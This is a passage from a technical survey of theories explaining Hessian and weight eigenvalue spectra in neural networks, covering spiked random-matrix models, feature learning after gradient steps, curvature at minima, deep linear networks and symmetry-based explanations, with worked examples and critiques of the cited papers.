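The fitted constants also cast doubt on the model. For independently drawn examples, the variance of every entry of $H_b$ is exactly proportional to $1/b$, which suggests $\upsilon = 1/2$. According to the experimental section, the best exponent was generally not 1/2 and seemed to change during training, although according to a later section 1/2 fits roughly best. If $A$ is the average Hessian, the noise averages to zero by definition, so $m$ should be zero, but the fitted $m$ generally grew during training.

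A spiked covariance matrix would produce a nonzero $m$ without any additive noise. In Baik and Silverstein's formula, a large true eigenvalue $\theta$ gives an outlier near $\theta+c$, where $c$ is the number of variables divided by the number of observations. This shift is the same for all large outliers and proportional to $1/b$, like the term $s(b)\,m$ with $\upsilon = 1$. The Gauss-Newton matrix of a batch resembles a sample covariance matrix, so a good fit to the formula containing $s(b)\,m$ does not show that the noise is additive.

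## Theories that follow the weights through training

Baskerville and colleagues fitted the spikes in their outlier formula to the trained network's own eigenvalues. To predict the spikes, we would need to know what training does to the weights. This is hard because nearly all the derivations so far hold the weights fixed while averaging over the data, whereas trained weights depend on the data. Several groups have found ways to handle this dependence, though each had to simplify the network, the data or the training.

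### One gradient step

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) analysed the first step of gradient descent on the hidden layer of the network $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}a^\top\phi(Wx)$ with squared loss. $W$ has $n$ rows (hidden units) and $d$ columns (inputs), with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$, and the entries of $a$ have variance $1/n$. The inputs are Gaussian, and a teacher function supplies the labels $y_i$, possibly with added noise. The number of examples $N$ grows in proportion to $n$ and $d$.

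Before training, the outputs are close to zero, so the prediction error on example $i$ is about $-y_i$. The gradient also contains the slope of each hidden unit. Replacing this slope by its mean $\sqrt\zeta$ has a negligible effect on the largest singular value of the update, and therefore

$$W_{\text{new}} \approx W + \eta\sqrt\zeta\;a\,\hat\beta^\top,\qquad \hat\beta = \frac1N\sum_i y_ix_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, in units that absorb a factor of $\sqrt n$. The update has rank one. Since $a$ and $\hat\beta$ are independent of $W$, the new weight matrix is an ordinary spiked model.

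If $n = d$, the squared singular values of $W$ fill the interval from 0 to 4. A rank-one term of size $\theta$ adds an outlier at $(\theta+1/\theta)^2$ if $\theta > 1$, for example at 6.25 if $\theta = 2$. Here $\theta = \eta\sqrt\zeta\,\|\hat\beta\|$, because $a$ has length close to 1. The vector $\hat\beta$ estimates $\beta$, the coefficients of the best linear fit to the teacher, and its squared length is about

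$$\|\beta\|^2 + \frac dN\,\mathbb E[y^2].$$

The second term is sampling noise, which can be large enough to produce an outlier by itself. Suppose the labels are pure noise with unit variance, $N = d$ and $\eta\sqrt\zeta = 2$. Then $\beta = 0$ but $\theta = 2$, so the weight matrix has an outlier at 6.25.

Ba and colleagues measured the benefit of the step by refitting the output layer on new data. If $\eta$ stays fixed as the width grows, the new hidden layer predicts better than the random one but cannot beat the best linear model of the inputs. If $\eta$ grows like $\sqrt n$, the spike's Frobenius norm is comparable to that of the random weight matrix, and the network beats the best linear model for some teachers.

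They also showed that the leading eigenvector of the conjugate kernel lines up with the training labels after the step. Fan and Wang had seen the same alignment in a network trained for much longer.

### Weight spectra after many steps

From the second step on, the gradient depends on the initial random weights, so the spikes are no longer independent of the random matrix. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, track this dependence with dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the network with equations for a typical neuron and for averages over neurons at different training steps. These averages go into a small matrix that depends on $z$, and the spectrum has an outlier at each $z$ where the determinant of this matrix is zero. The matrix grows with the number of steps but not with the width. The bulk remains a Marchenko-Pastur law, since the number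 of rank-one updates is fixed.

The predicted outliers agreed with simulations of a tanh network with three hidden layers that learned a simple polynomial target. Lauditi and colleagues did not solve the equations for convolutional ResNets on CIFAR-10, but they measured the singular values of a hidden layer at widths from 256 to 2,048. As expected, the bulk stayed in place for thousands of training steps while a few outliers separated from it.

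The pattern broke down on larger tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the bulk shifted and grew a tail to the right. The bulk changed more in GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens of web text. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to the number of outputs. Each step adds at most one rank-one term per output, and a language model with a width of 768 has about 50,000 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. The updates therefore need not have low rank, even after one step. Their theory for this case covers only a single step in a linear network.

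An outlier may also carry no information about the target. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) describes outliers that training on fresh examples creates in the first-layer weights. They appear in directions perpendicular to every direction the teacher depends on, and the data have no special direction among them.

These results describe weight matrices, and deriving the curvature from them takes another calculation. In a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs, each Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is a sum $a+b$ of two squared singular values, one from each weight matrix, so a single outlier in $W_1$ raises one eigenvalue for every output. Lauditi and colleagues did a similar calculation for deep linear networks to predict the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel during training. The predicted eigenvalue correctly gave the largest stable step size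 at different widths. There is no comparably simple rule for nonlinear networks.

### Curvature computed from new data

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025) calculate the curvature directly in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*. Their inputs come from $k$ Gaussian clusters with means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ and noise of variance $s^2$ in every direction. The loss depends on an input only through its inner products with $m$ weight vectors, where $m$ stays fixed while the input dimension $d$ and the number of examples $N$ grow in proportion. This covers logistic regression with $m$ classes and one-hidden-layer networks with $m$ hidden units.

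The Hessian block for one weight vector then has the form

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

For class $\alpha$ in logistic regression, $D_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for class $\alpha$. In the gradient second-moment matrix, $D_i = (p_i-1)^2$ for examples of class $\alpha$ and $p_i^2$ for all others.

Each $D_i$ depends on $x_i$ only through the component of $x_i$ in the span of the $m$ weight vectors and the $k$ means. The rest of $x_i$ is Gaussian noise independent of $D_i$. In these remaining directions, the block is a sample covariance matrix with independent example weights, so the general Marchenko-Pastur equation gives the bulk. The other $m+k$ directions can add at most $m+k$ outliers above the bulk.

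Rotating the inputs, means and weights together doesn't change the spectra, so only the lengths of the mean and weight vectors and the angles between them matter. The Gram matrix, which contains all the inner products of these vectors, determines both. For three classes and three weight vectors, it has 21 distinct entries, and training can change 15 of them. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the Gram matrix determines both the bulk and the outliers of each diagonal block. The same was true of Liao and Mahoney's single neuron, which has one weight vector.

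The theory tracks training using an earlier result about stochastic gradient descent that sees each example only once, which says that the Gram matrix follows a closed system of differential equations as the dimension grows. Solving these equations and putting the solution into the spectral formulas gives the spectrum at any point in training.

The Hessian spectrum of logistic regression with all weights at zero can be worked out by hand when the $k$ classes are equally common and their means are perpendicular unit vectors. Every probability is $1/k$, so $D_i = (k-1)/k^2$ for all examples, and the Hessian block is a rescaled spiked covariance matrix. In each of the $k$ mean directions, the signal is $1/(ks^2)$ times the noise variance. By Baik and Silverstein's threshold, outliers appear when $1/(ks^2) > \sqrt{d/N}$.

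In the gradient second-moment matrix, the block's own class has weight $(k-1)^2/k^2$ and each other class has weight $1/k^2$. The average weight is again $(k-1)/k^2$, so the two blocks have almost the same trace, but their outliers appear at different noise levels. The table shows each block's outliers for three classes and $N = 4d$, calculated from the outlier equation.

| Noise variance $s^2$ | Hessian outliers | Gradient second-moment outliers |
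|---|---|---|
| above 1.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 1.13 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.17 to 0.67 | 3 | 1 |
| below 0.17 | 3 | 3 |

The eigenvector of the gradient matrix's first outlier points along the mean of the block's own class, whose examples have four times the weight of the others. Two matrices with nearly equal traces, computed from the same data at the same network weights, can therefore have different numbers of outliers.

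The three Hessian outliers start out equal, but training splits them immediately. Suppose a little training raises the probability of class $\alpha$ from 0.333 to 0.4 on its own examples and lowers it to 0.3 on the others. Then $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.222 to 0.24 on class $\alpha$'s examples and falls to 0.21 on those of the other two classes, so one outlier grows and two shrink. The average of $p(1-p)$ barely changes, and Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the bulk does not move to first order.

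They also found that starting from random weights instead of zero can add outliers whose eigenvectors point along the initial weight vectors and are perpendicular to all the class means.

The theorems require the matrices to be computed from data not used in training. In simulations on synthetic data with 20,000 input dimensions and three clusters, spectra from the training examples looked much the same as spectra from new ones. Each training example was used at most once, so the simulations do not cover networks trained repeatedly on the same examples until they fit them.

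### Curvature computed from the training data

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) removed the need for new data. They train the first layer of a one-hidden-layer network by gradient descent on the full dataset and compute the Hessian from the same examples. They prove formulas for the bulk and the outliers of the Hessian's spectrum as the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion, with the number of hidden units and the number of steps fixed.

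Montanari and Wang focus on "hard" directions, which affect the label but do not appear in the average gradient. If the label is $y = (w_*^\top x)^2$, for example, changing the sign of $w_*$ does not change any label, so the first few gradient steps do not favour either sign. They prove that the weights stay nearly perpendicular to such directions for any fixed number of steps. With enough examples per input dimension, however, the Hessian develops negative outlier eigenvalues whose eigenvectors point partly along the hard directions.

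Liao and Mahoney's phase-retrieval neuron shows where a negative outlier can come from. Its Hessian gives each example the weight $3h^2-y$, where $h = w^\top x$. Suppose that $\|w_*\| = 1$ and $w$ is perpendicular to $w_*$. With unlimited data, the gradient is zero when $\|w\|^2 = 1/3$. At that point the curvature is 2 along $w$, −2 along $w_*$ and 0 in every other direction. With few examples, sampling noise spreads the zero eigenvalues into a wide bulk that can hide the eigenvalue at −2.

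Montanari and Wang conjecture that gradient descent learns a hard direction by following this negative curvature, and therefore succeeds only if the outlier exists. For a single neuron with a smooth activation (GeLU) on this task, the outlier appears at about 6 examples per input dimension. In simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions, the success rate rose around the same ratio. By comparison, an optimal algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension.

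A theorem gives the spectrum after a fixed number of steps. The simulations support a link between that spectrum and later learning, but the link is still a hypothesis. This outlier is derived from the data distribution, the network and the training procedure, rather than fitted to a measured spectrum. The inputs are again Gaussian.

### Spectra at a minimum

At the end of training, the gradient is zero. Pennington and Bahri replaced this condition with the assumption of independent errors. The Kac-Rice formula retains it. For a random loss, it gives the expected number of critical points in a region as

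$$\int \mathbb E\big[\,|\det H(\theta)|\;\big|\;\nabla L(\theta)=0\,\big]\;p_\theta(0)\,d\theta,$$

where $p_\theta(0)$ is the probability density of a zero gradient at $\theta$. If the expected number is tiny, the region almost certainly contains no critical point.

In *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026) use this formula to bound the number of local minima for Gaussian inputs and losses that depend on a fixed number of projections. The bound applies to one-hidden-layer networks with few hidden units. For strictly convex losses, which exclude such networks, they prove that the bound determines the minimum, and they derive the Hessian's spectrum there. They leave non-convex examples to a companion paper. Their experiments use synthetic data and Fashion-MNIST.

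Logistic regression shows how fitting the data changes the spectrum. Let $h_i^-$ be the output on example $i$ of a model trained without that example. Including the example pulls the output towards its label, to the value that solves

$$h_i = h_i^- - \gamma\,\ell'(h_i).$$

Here $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly one example can move its own output. If $\gamma = 2$, $h_i^- = 0$ and the label is positive, the output moves to 0.67, and the example's weight in the Hessian, $p(1-p)$, falls from 0.25 to 0.22. The general Marchenko-Pastur equation still gives the bulk, but it uses the distribution of these shifted weights.

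*A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026) calculates the spectrum at trained solutions of a non-convex network. It uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers but does not prove them. The network is a tree committee machine, which has one hidden layer of $K$ units, each receiving a separate group of inputs. Only the first layer is trainable, and a teacher with the same architecture supplies the labels. The loss is squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights.

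The calculation first finds a few averages that describe a typical trained solution, such as the length of its weight vector and its overlap with the teacher. The Stieltjes transform $g(z)$ then satisfies a cubic equation whose coefficients depend on training only through these averages. The equation has the same structure as Pennington and Bahri's cubic, with $z$ appearing only in the coefficients of $g$ and $g^2$.

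A count of terms suggests why. Because the network has one output and a fixed output layer, the output gradients at different examples behave like independent noise vectors of nearly equal length, which gives a Marchenko-Pastur law for the Gauss-Newton matrix. The residual matrix has one block per hidden unit, and when $K$ is large each block is a sum of many small terms, which gives a shifted semicircle. These are the two ingredients of Pennington and Bahri's model, and they seem to suit this architecture better than a fully connected one, though the trained solution now determines their sizes.

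Annesi and colleagues compared the formula with gradient descent on networks with 2,000 weights and 20 hidden units. The match was excellent for regression and most of the classification experiments. The results differed slightly for classification at intermediate amounts of data, where the replica calculation gives a complicated hierarchy of solutions. The researchers suspect that gradient descent had not yet reached the typical solutions there.

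Because the formula gives a limiting density, it misses outliers. In classification with plenty of data, $K$ eigenvalues separated from the lower end of the bulk, and their eigenvectors aligned closely with the teacher. Annesi and colleagues used only synthetic Gaussian inputs.

### Linear networks trained to fit their data

For a linear network with uncorrelated inputs, Zhao and colleagues' formula for the Gauss-Newton matrix holds at any weights, including weights that depend on the data. We therefore need only the singular values that training produces.

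In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) consider a linear target that maps $d$ inputs to $k$ outputs and has $r$ singular values equal to 1, with the rest zero. They assume that the layers are balanced: neighbouring layers have the same nonzero singular values and matching singular vectors. With one hidden layer, a perfect fit then requires each layer to have $r$ singular values equal to 1. The residual matrix is zero, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are the sums $a+b$, where $a$ belongs to one of $k$ output directions and $b$ to one of $d$ input directions.

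With $L$ weight layers, the sum becomes $\sum_{\ell=1}^L a^{L-\ell}b^{\ell-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ are squared singular values of a single layer. If $a = b = 1$, every layer contributes 1. If one is 1 and the other is 0, only one term is nonzero.

| Directions that the target uses | Number of pairs | Eigenvalue, one hidden layer | Eigenvalue, $L$ weight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| both input and output | $r^2$ | 2 | $L$ |
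| only one of them | $r(d+k-2r)$ | 1 | 1 |
| neither | $(d-r)(k-r)$ | 0 | 0 |

The nonzero eigenvalues form two groups, and the ratio of the large eigenvalues to the small ones equals the number of weight layers, so it is 2 for one hidden layer. Deng and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches this spectrum if the initial weights are balanced and their singular vectors match those of the target. In a simulation with three weight layers, 10 inputs, 16 outputs and $r = 4$, they found the predicted 16 large and 72 smaller eigenvalues. When they added tanh after every layer, the ratio still tracked the number of layers in networks with 2 to 7 layers. All these data were synthetic and uncorrelated.

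They conclude that a gap in the Hessian's spectrum does not require unbalanced data. This holds for the ratio, but the target still determines the sizes of the groups. If $r = d = k$, the lower group is empty and there is no gap between nonzero eigenvalues. The target's nonzero singular values must also be similar. With one hidden layer, the groups overlap once the largest of these values is more than twice the smallest. In many trained classifiers, the outliers are separated from the bulk by much more than a factor of 2.

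Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, start from the labels of a classification task instead. Each label is a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, so the average of $yy^\top$ is a diagonal matrix of class shares. If a linear network fits these labels perfectly from uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the squared singular values of its input-output map are the class shares. Balanced layers divide each singular value evenly among themselves, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is

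$$\lambda_{\max} = L\,\alpha_{\max}^{\,1-1/L},$$

where $\alpha_{\max}$ is the share of the largest class. With one hidden layer, this is $2\sqrt{\alpha_{\max}}$, which equals 0.63 for ten equal classes and 1.41 if one class has half the examples. If a linear map cannot fit the labels perfectly, the formula is an upper bound for the Gauss-Newton matrix at the best linear fit.

(Their count of nonzero eigenvalues is too low, because it omits sums in which one of the two terms is zero. For 784 uncorrelated inputs, 256 hidden units and ten outputs, it gives 2,560 instead of 7,840. This does not affect the largest eigenvalue.)

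Balance matters because networks that compute the same function can have different curvature. Doubling $W_1$ and halving $W_2$ leaves the outputs unchanged, but for a pair with $a = b = 1$ it raises $a^2 + b^2$ from 2 to $4+\frac14 = 4.25$. Balanced layers give the smallest sum. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) bounds the smallest top eigenvalue among all solutions that minimise the training loss, and the bound grows linearly with depth.

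Singh and colleagues tested the theory on 5,000-image subsets of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, after transforming the inputs to be uncorrelated with equal variances. In linear networks with one hidden layer, the sums $a+b$ predicted the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues better as training reduced the errors.

They then varied the share of the largest class in networks with four weight layers and dropped the assumptions one at a time. With standard random initialization instead of balanced layers, the top eigenvalue still rose with the share of the largest class, as predicted. With tanh instead of the linear activation, the values differed somewhat but the trend was similar. On the raw images, the prediction failed, and the top eigenvalue had no consistent relation to the class shares.

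Another calculation by Singh and colleagues helps explain the failure. For a network of $L$ balanced layers whose largest singular value is $\sigma$, the top Gauss-Newton eigenvalue lies between $v\,\sigma^{2(L-1)}$ and $L$ times that value, where $v$ is the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. They constructed balanced networks with one hidden layer that computed the best linear fit to the labels. The top eigenvalue was at the upper limit for uncorrelated inputs but close to the lower limit for raw images, where the factor of 2 from depth had almost disappeared. The linear fit needs only small coefficients along the direction in which raw images vary most, so that direction adds a large curvature through one layer and very little through the other.

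## Symmetry as an explanation without random matrices

In the linear networks that Deng and colleagues analysed, large groups of Hessian eigenvalues are exactly equal. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, Arjevani (2026) argues that such repetitions come from symmetry, and that the clusters and outliers of trained networks are repeated eigenvalues that have moved apart. He sets out to explain the experiments of Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016). His explanation of trained networks treats no matrix as random and applies to networks of any size. Arjevani and Field (2020) had already used symmetry to split Hessians into blocks in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*.

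### How symmetry repeats eigenvalues

Suppose that an orthogonal matrix $g$, such as a rotation or a permutation of the coordinates, leaves the Hessian unchanged, meaning that $g^\top Hg = H$. Then $Hg = gH$, so if $Hv = \lambda v$, then $H(gv) = \lambda(gv)$. If $gv$ is not a multiple of $v$, the eigenvalue $\lambda$ has at least two linearly independent eigenvectors.

For example, permuting the coordinates does not change a $k\times k$ matrix with $a$ on the diagonal and $b$ everywhere else. The vector of ones has eigenvalue $a+(k-1)b$. The vector $(1,-1,0,\dots,0)$ has eigenvalue $a-b$, and permuting its entries gives $k-1$ independent eigenvectors with this eigenvalue. For $k=3$, $a=2$ and $b=1$, the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1. Changing the diagonal to 2.1, 2 and 1.9 breaks the symmetry and splits the repeated eigenvalue 1 into about 0.94 and 1.06.

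A symmetry can force eigenvalues to be equal only if the transformation preserves lengths. The curvature $x^2+4y^2$ stays the same if we replace $(x,y)$ with $(2y,x/2)$, yet its matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 4. Every positive-definite matrix has many symmetries of this looser kind, so they do not force any eigenvalues to be equal.

### Two classes

Sagun and colleagues use two Gaussian clouds with unit variance, centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The correct log-odds are $2s$, where $s = x_1+x_2$. Arjevani studies a ReLU network with two hidden layers of two units each that computes these log-odds exactly, using one chain of units for inputs with $s>0$ and the other for $s<0$. Because the probabilities are correct, the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix with unlimited data.

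Replacing $x$ with $-x$ swaps the two classes and the two chains, so both chains have the same curvature. No input uses both chains, so without an output bias they contribute separate, identical blocks to the Hessian, and every nonzero eigenvalue occurs twice.

The values follow from a short calculation. For $s>0$ and no biases, a small weight change alters the log-odds by $sA+tB$, where $t = x_1-x_2$. $A$ combines changes from all three layers, with squared coefficients that sum to 8. $B$ involves only the first layer, with squared coefficients that sum to 2. Weighting by $p(1-p)$ and averaging gives

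$$8\,\mathbb E\big[p(1-p)\,s^2\,\mathbb 1[s>0]\big]\approx0.21,\qquad 2\,\mathbb E\big[p(1-p)\,t^2\,\mathbb 1[s>0]\big]\approx0.12.$$

The same method covers the networks with biases.

| Network | Parameters | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | 12 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.12, 0.12 |
| Biases in the hidden layers | 16 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.12, 0.12, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Biases in all layers | 18 | 0.50, 0.39, 0.12, 0.12, 0.06, 0.05 |

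The output bias acts on both sides of the line $s=0$, so it couples the chains and splits two of the pairs. The top pair becomes the two isolated eigenvalues that Sagun and colleagues observed. Class means would also produce two outliers here, since 92% of each class lies on its own side of the line, but they don't explain the other pairs.

The pairs also depend on how the weights are scaled. In the network without biases, doubling the weights into one first-layer unit and halving those out of it leaves the outputs unchanged but changes the top pair to 0.48 and 0.21. Arjevani reports that the Adam optimiser consistently converged to the evenly scaled solutions.

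### Many classes

For $k$ classes, Arjevani draws the centres at random from the unit sphere in $k$ dimensions and uses $2k$ units in each hidden layer, without biases. For his symmetric reference, he replaces the centres with the nearest set of perpendicular unit vectors. Permuting the classes is then equivalent to an orthogonal transformation of the inputs, which leaves the Hessian unchanged if we permute the weights to match. Of the $8k^2$ eigenvalues, $4k^2+4k$ are exactly zero, and only $2k-1$ stay away from zero as $k$ grows.

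These $2k-1$ eigenvalues come from the positive mean of ReLU activations, which also produces outliers in random networks. Here the second hidden layer lets each output shift by one amount when it is positive and another when it is negative, which gives $2k$ directions. Shifting all the outputs together has no effect under softmax, so $2k-1$ remain. For large $k$, the calculated curvature is about 0.56 for $k-1$ directions, 0.085 for one, and 0.07 for the other $k-1$.

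With the original centres, the symmetry is gone and the top value splits into $k-1$ separate outliers. Arjevani uses this split to explain why the number of outliers roughly matches the number of classes.

The argument is weaker at realistic sizes. He proves an upper bound of $32/k$ on the eigenvalues for the large family of weak directions. In his plotted example, $k$ is 15 and the bound is 2.1, well above 0.56, so it does not explain the separation visible in the plot.

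The reference is also not very close to the original. By the Marchenko-Pastur law for a square matrix, the singular values of $k$ random centres in $k$ dimensions spread from about 0 to 2, whereas those of perpendicular unit vectors are all 1. In some directions the correction is therefore as large as the reference itself, too large for standard perturbation bounds to say much. The leading group probably stays together anyway, because its eigenvalues depend on averages over many hidden units, but that reason does not require a nearby symmetric problem. (Sagun and colleagues used 100 dimensions. Ten random centres there have singular values between about 0.7 and 1.3, so the reference is closer.)

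### Evidence against other explanations

Arjevani objects that limiting laws for large matrices cannot explain a pattern that appears even in very small networks. The 18-parameter example supports this objection. But it does not apply to Papyan's class decomposition, which is exact at any size.

He also objects to explaining the zero eigenvalues by a shortage of data. Once the examples outnumber the parameters, the rank bound on the Gauss-Newton matrix no longer forces any eigenvalues to be zero, but the bulk near zero remains. In the two-class network with all its biases, 12 of the 18 eigenvalues are zero even with unlimited data.

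He also proves a more general result for larger networks. Take a ReLU network with one output, $h$ inputs and two hidden layers of width $h$, and suppose that all weights and biases into the second hidden layer are positive. For almost all such weights, the Hessian has at least $h(h-1)$ zero eigenvalues. This holds for any data and any loss, even away from critical points. For $h=100$, at least 9,900 of the 20,301 eigenvalues are zero.

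The reason is that every unit in the second hidden layer is always active, so the layer is linear and many changes to its weights cancel at the output. Random weights almost never make every unit always active, and the guarantee fails if a smooth activation (GELU) replaces the ReLU. The result is a good argument against the shortage-of-data explanation, but not against random-matrix theory in general, because Pennington and Worah's formula already puts half of a linear network's eigenvalues at zero with unlimited data.

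The third objection concerns regression. Arjevani trained a network with two hidden layers of width $d$ to compute $\sum_i\max(x_i,0)$ from $d$ Gaussian inputs. The number of outliers grew in proportion to $d$, although there were no classes and only one output. At the solutions he analyses, one eigenvalue grows like $d^2$, and the others that grow do so like $d$.

A linear network with one hidden layer shows how this can happen. Let $f(x) = \mathbf 1^\top Wx$ with $W = I$, so that each of the $d$ hidden units has output weight 1. By the earlier rule for linear networks, each nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of the output weight vector, which is $d$, plus a squared singular value of $W$, which is 1. Each input direction has one such eigenvalue, so $d$ eigenvalues equal $d+1$. The number of outputs therefore does not always determine the number of outliers. Karakida and colleagues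 found one large outlier per output for random weights, which is consistent with this example because their output weights do not add up in the same way.

### A random network at initialisation

Random networks are also symmetric, but only on average. Permuting the hidden units changes the weights of a particular network but not their distribution, so the average Hessian over initialisations stays the same. Arjevani applies this symmetry to a ReLU network with two hidden layers of width $h$, two outputs, cross-entropy loss and a fixed input dimension $d$. Its weights are Gaussian, with variance $2/d$ in the first layer and $2/h$ in the others.

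Consider the changes to the middle weight matrix whose rows and columns all sum to zero. They form a space of dimension $(h-1)^2$, and symmetry gives the average Hessian a single repeated eigenvalue there, at most

$$\frac{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{2dh}\Big(1-\frac1\pi\Big).$$

For the two-class data this is $0.68/h$. The Hessian of a single network also has no negative curvature in this space, so if its eigenvalues there are small on average, few of them can be large. At $h = 1{,}000$, his theorem implies that at least 85% of the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 0.1 with probability at least 95%. This share tends to 1 as the width grows.

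This is consistent with the positive lower edge of the random square network, which has as many outputs as hidden units. Arjevani's network has only two outputs, so its average curvature shrinks as the width grows, in line with the $k/n$ argument. If his network had $h$ outputs, squared loss would add up the curvature from all of them, but softmax would weight each by roughly $1/h$, so most eigenvalues would still approach zero under softmax.

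The theorem covers the Hessian that automatic differentiation computes, which omits the curvature from the kinks of the ReLU. Arjevani gives the example of $\max(x-w,0)$, averaged over a standard Gaussian $x$. At $w=0$, the second derivative of this average is about 0.40. Automatic differentiation instead averages the second derivatives for individual examples, which are zero for almost every $x$, so it gives zero. Hessians measured in ReLU networks can therefore miss part of the curvature of the expected loss, although the missing part averages to zero at solutions that predict the correct probabilities.

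### Symmetry in networks trained on images

Real image classes are not interchangeable, so a trained network would have to make them approximately interchangeable. Arjevani looks for linear maps that exchange the hidden features of one class with those of another, and calls the appearance of these maps neural registration.

He tested the idea on a network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST with squared loss. He built the maps from the measured class means and redefined length in parameter space so that the corresponding weight changes preserve it. The eigenvalues for the last layer, and for the last two layers, then formed narrow bands. Under the ordinary definition of length, which gives the usual Hessian eigenvalues, the bands spread into clusters.

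For any positive-definite matrix, some definition of length makes all the eigenvalues equal, so narrow bands are convincing only if there are independent grounds for the definition. For the last layer, the class means constrain the definition. For the last two layers, Arjevani also fitted a change of coordinates to improve the match, which weakens that result. Neither test predicts where the clusters lie in the ordinary spectrum.

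For a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, he measured features rather than Hessian eigenvalues. The classes became easier to exchange towards the last blocks, while the scatter within each class shrank. The maps already send one class mean to another, so the exchange becomes exact once the scatter disappears. Neural collapse is therefore enough to explain this result. He also shows that classes can become exchangeable without collapse in a five-layer network on Gaussian clusters, but he set that network's weights by hand.

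He previews graph networks and transformers only briefly and leaves full accounts to later work. His analysis of AlexNet, an early image classifier, is more detailed, but it assumes one channel per convolutional layer, no biases or normalisation, and a solution chosen in advance.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, offer a more direct test for the bulk. They start from the symmetry behind a linear network's zero eigenvalues and break it gradually with an activation that has slope 1 for positive inputs and $1-\varepsilon$ for negative ones:

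$$\phi(z) = \Big(1-\frac\varepsilon2\Big)z+\frac\varepsilon2|z|.$$

In a one-hidden-layer network with Gaussian inputs and the same weights as its teacher, the cross terms between the linear and $|z|$ parts of the activation average to zero. The Hessian is then $(1-\varepsilon/2)^2$ times that of a linear network plus $(\varepsilon/2)^2$ times that of a network with activation $|z|$. Nearly all the eigenvalues that are zero at $\varepsilon = 0$ grow like $\varepsilon^2$.

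Pennington and Worah's formula implies the same growth. In their formula, the lower half of the spectrum lies between $\eta-\zeta$ and $\eta'-\zeta$, and both bounds are proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ for this activation with its mean subtracted. The formula also gives the density of these eigenvalues, and the symmetry argument identifies their eigenvectors.

Kühn and Rosenow checked the eigenvectors in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on CIFAR-10 to 53% test accuracy. They rescaled the 100 leading input directions to equal variance and left the variances of the others much smaller. A linear network with the same weights would then have 900 directions of high curvature, one for each pairing of a leading input direction with one of the nine independent outputs.

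Apart from nine outliers, which they attribute to the mean gradient, the leading 900 Hessian eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the linear network's flat directions, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 0.998. The top 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95% of the 900 high-curvature directions, so the other 400,000 or so eigenvectors must lie almost entirely in the flat ones. With the original variances, the boundary was gradual because input directions with little variance also produce small eigenvalues.
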